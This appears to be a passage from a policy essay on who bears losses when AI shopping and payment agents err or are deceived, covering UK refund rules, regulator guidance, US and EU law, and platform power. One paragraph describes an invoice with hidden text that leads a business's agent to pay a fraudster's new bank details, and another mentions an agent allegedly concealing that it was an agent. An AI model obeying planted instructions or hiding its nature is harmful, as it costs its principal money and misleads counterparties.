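Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card issuer jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, as the £180 shoes did. But the law requires a certain link between issuer, customer and seller, and an intermediary such as an agent's own wallet can break that link.

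Money sent by bank transfer is harder to recover. As RUSI explains, UK rules offer two ways to get it back. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the bank must promptly refund a payment the customer didn't authorise. But customers can consent in advance without approving each transaction, so the bank can argue that this customer authorised the purchase by setting the agent to work.

The second route covers *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a fraudster tricks somebody into sending money. Since October 2024, payment providers have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for such losses. As introduced, the scheme covers up to £85,000 and splits the cost equally between the sender's provider and the recipient's. The fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and the rules don't specify what happens when the fraudster deceives only software.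 Such a payment may qualify under neither route, because it could count as authorised under the first and involve too little human decision for the second.

On the second route, the customer can reasonably reply that people ordinarily say a fraudster who lies to a purchasing employee has deceived the employer, and a court could take the same view of an agent. The bank's best answer is that an employee, unlike an agent, can be a witness and exercise judgement, and that the scheme was written with human victims in mind. Careful logging can't settle this dispute, because it is about what counts as deceiving a consumer.

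RUSI's own example shows where logging does matter. A small business lets its agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent obeys. The owner authorised the agent to pay suppliers, but perhaps only using bank details the business had already verified. A signed mandate could record this restriction, and its wording, taken from a settings page, could determine who loses the money. If it read "pay existing suppliers at the account numbers on file", the owner would have a strong argument that the payment was unauthorised and the bank should refund it. If it read "pay invoices below £1,000", the bank would have the better argument.

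In October, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan warned about "rogue agents" and told customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". A bank that lets outside agents into its customers' accounts would like the customer or the agent's provider to bear the risk, but the provider may try to shift it back through its terms.

### Who answers for an agent in law

In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open". UK regulators have answered part of that question. *The Future of Agentic AI*, published in March 2026 by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), describes agentic AI as a shift from a tool to something that acts on a user's behalf. The DRCF's members are the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator,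 Ofcom. According to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*, the regulators stressed that an organisation's legal responsibilities stay the same however autonomous its agent is. They also conceded, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, that opaque interactions among many agents and cascading errors may make it harder to establish who is responsible.

The same month, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) told businesses that they are as responsible for an agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is. A business that breaks that law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

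On 30 October the four regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for consumers. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about what they expect of firms that launch such products (DRCF, 2026). They complained in the letter that firms had not consistently approached them early or openly.

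The FCA went into more detail on payments. In October it was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). Its guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), followed in late November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises the main points. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it. They have to understand how autonomous it is and which controls it needs in normal operation and under stress. Firms should also prepare for customers' own agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents at all, and what liabilities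 they would take on by doing so.

A company also can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider. An assistant that only explains loans may not need authorisation, but it may if it later starts arranging them. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports separate guidance for consumers, who can either approve each transaction or let the agent act within preset limits. Using preset limits saves time but, as with the loafers, may make it harder for a customer to argue later that a payment was unauthorised.

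These positions make the shop responsible when its agent misleads a customer. They are less helpful when a customer's own agent makes the mistake. The customer is the principal, but a technology company built the agent, chose its model and can change its behaviour overnight. Treating the customer as the responsible employer makes little sense if the customer couldn't have trained or supervised the agent.

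American law has long allowed programs to make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. Its drafters anticipated that such programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to cover them. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made through electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither statute specifies how to attribute an agent's action when someone has tricked the agent.

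US payment rules may be harsher than British ones for the owner of a deceived agent. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Nobody has settled whether software is such a "person". Bank supervisors have also left a gap. Joshi and colleagues note that the guidance three federal agencies jointly issued in April 2026 on the risks of banks' models excludes generative and agentic AI, though it reminds banks that they remain responsible for governing both.

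The European Union has no general rule on who is bound by a contract that an AI agent makes. Its e-commerce directive of 2000 requires member states to allow electronic contracts, and leaves the rest to national contract law. The AI Act regulates how companies develop and use AI systems, not whether a purchase is binding. The UK relies on existing rules, and the law firm Ashurst expects the growing difference between the two approaches to affect businesses that operate in both places. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover the £180.

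The agent itself cannot owe money under any of these laws. This suits enforcement, because a fine would be pointless against a program but would give its owner or provider a reason to fix it.

### Private platforms as rule-makers

If governments don't set the conditions for entering agent markets, the companies that own the infrastructure will. A platform can decide which credentials count, which agents may enter and what happens to those it suspects. It may also sell its own agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users, alleging that Comet concealed that it was an agent. Requiring agents to identify themselves makes fraud harder, but it also lets a retailer recognise and block a rival's agent.

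Loosemore (2026) warns in *Latest Agentic Score* that citizens will soon send agents to deal with government offices, and that if ministers wait, large technology companies will shape how this works in their own interest. Rules that suit shopping may be wrong for a disability benefit, because a claimant who dislikes the rules can't go to another benefits office the way a shopper can go to another store. Donnat adds that early choices become harder to undo as businesses and users build on them.

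A partial reply is that a public authority can influence a platform's rules before the product reaches anybody. Meta told the CMA of its plans several weeks before it launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026. After discussions, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers, as the CMA (2026) reported on the day of the launch. The CMA also warned suppliers that their terms must not surprise customers about where responsibility lies when something goes wrong. However, the discussions were private, and the CMA's statement doesn't list the changes. The CMA's intervention also concerned consumer protection, so it doesn't help a small seller whose agent the platform excludes.

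More of the remedy would have to come from the design of the institution. Noriega wanted an auditor to be able to check the auction house as well as the bidders. A platform could publish its entry conditions, suspensions and appeal outcomes in a form that outsiders can check. Companies that don't run the markets could issue the credentials, so that an agent excluded from one platform would keep its identity elsewhere. Platforms have reason to resist both measures, and the UK guidance doesn't require either.

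A fairly run market can still produce unequal results. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If a platform sells the best agents at the highest price, people who can afford those agents will get most of the benefit, even when the same rules apply to everyone.

### Automatic execution and mistakes

Automatic execution protects honest sellers because buyers can't delay payments that software makes, but it also carries out mistakes. In April 2017, a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left its market with almost no orders. A trading program owned by the firm B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held by a majority that Quoine had broken its contract, because its terms made completed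 trades irreversible.

The losing side had argued that the trades were an obvious mistake, which can cancel a contract if the other party knew about it. Programs don't know things in the required sense, so the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the code. The programmer had included the extreme price as a precaution for an empty market, not to exploit a known error. This test works tolerably for a fixed trading program, but it would work badly for a language model that arrives at a price during a negotiation, since no programmer chose that price or anything like it.

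Legislators have started to write more suitable rules. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties agree otherwise, one party can't rely on an action by the other's automated system if it knew, or ought to have known, that the other party couldn't reasonably have expected that action. The American statute offers narrower protection. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes undo it if the program gave no chance to correct it. This helps someone who types 100 instead of 10, but not an owner whose agent makes the error.

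A right to cancel is also of limited use if nobody can reverse the payment. In June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts, to take about 3.6 million ether. Most Ethereum users then adopted a changed version of the ledger that returned the money, while a minority refused and kept the original running as a separate currency. People could therefore reverse a transaction even on a supposedly irreversible system, but they had no agreed procedure for doing so and would not have done it for a small consumer purchase.

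A market operator could prepare to reverse payments by holding large or unusual ones for a day, releasing small ones immediately and keeping a reserve for refunds. Delays make honest sellers wait for their money, and dishonest buyers can abuse refunds by keeping the goods and claiming they never arrived. Short delays with a fixed deadline for complaints are probably the best compromise for ordinary goods. A day's delay would be too long for agents that trade computing power by the second, so their markets would have to rely more on deposits.

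### Sanctions across institutions

A seller suspended from one market can keep trading in another whose operator doesn't know or care about the suspension. A shared blacklist could prevent this, but it would also multiply the harm of a mistake. An honest seller wrongly suspended for a week in one market would be suspended for a week in all of them, and monitors produce many false accusations when most trades are honest. Competing operators that agree on whom to exclude may also break competition law, especially if the excluded trader undercuts their own shops.

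Markets could share findings and let each operator decide the penalty. A signed record would state which rule the seller broke, what evidence the market relied on, and whether an appeal was still open. It would also need to identify the principal, not just the agent's key. Another market could then ignore conduct that its own rules allow, such as reselling a ticket, and act on conduct that they forbid, such as taking money for goods that never existed. The approach of Joshi and colleagues would let that market's policy name the institutions whose findings it accepts.

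International trade has a working model for this in the New York Convention of 1958, under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce the decisions of private arbitrators in other countries without rehearing the case. Courts can refuse if the losing party had no proper notice or no chance to present its case, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy. An agent market could write arbitration into its membership contract, so that courts abroad could enforce a decision against the principal's assets there. Business traders can already do this, provided a person or panel really hears the dispute. It is doubtful whether a court would accept a fine that a program imposed in milliseconds, and many countries restrict arbitration clauses in consumer contracts. Arbitration also costs far more than £180, so for small frauds a market still depends on deposits, card networks and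 banks.
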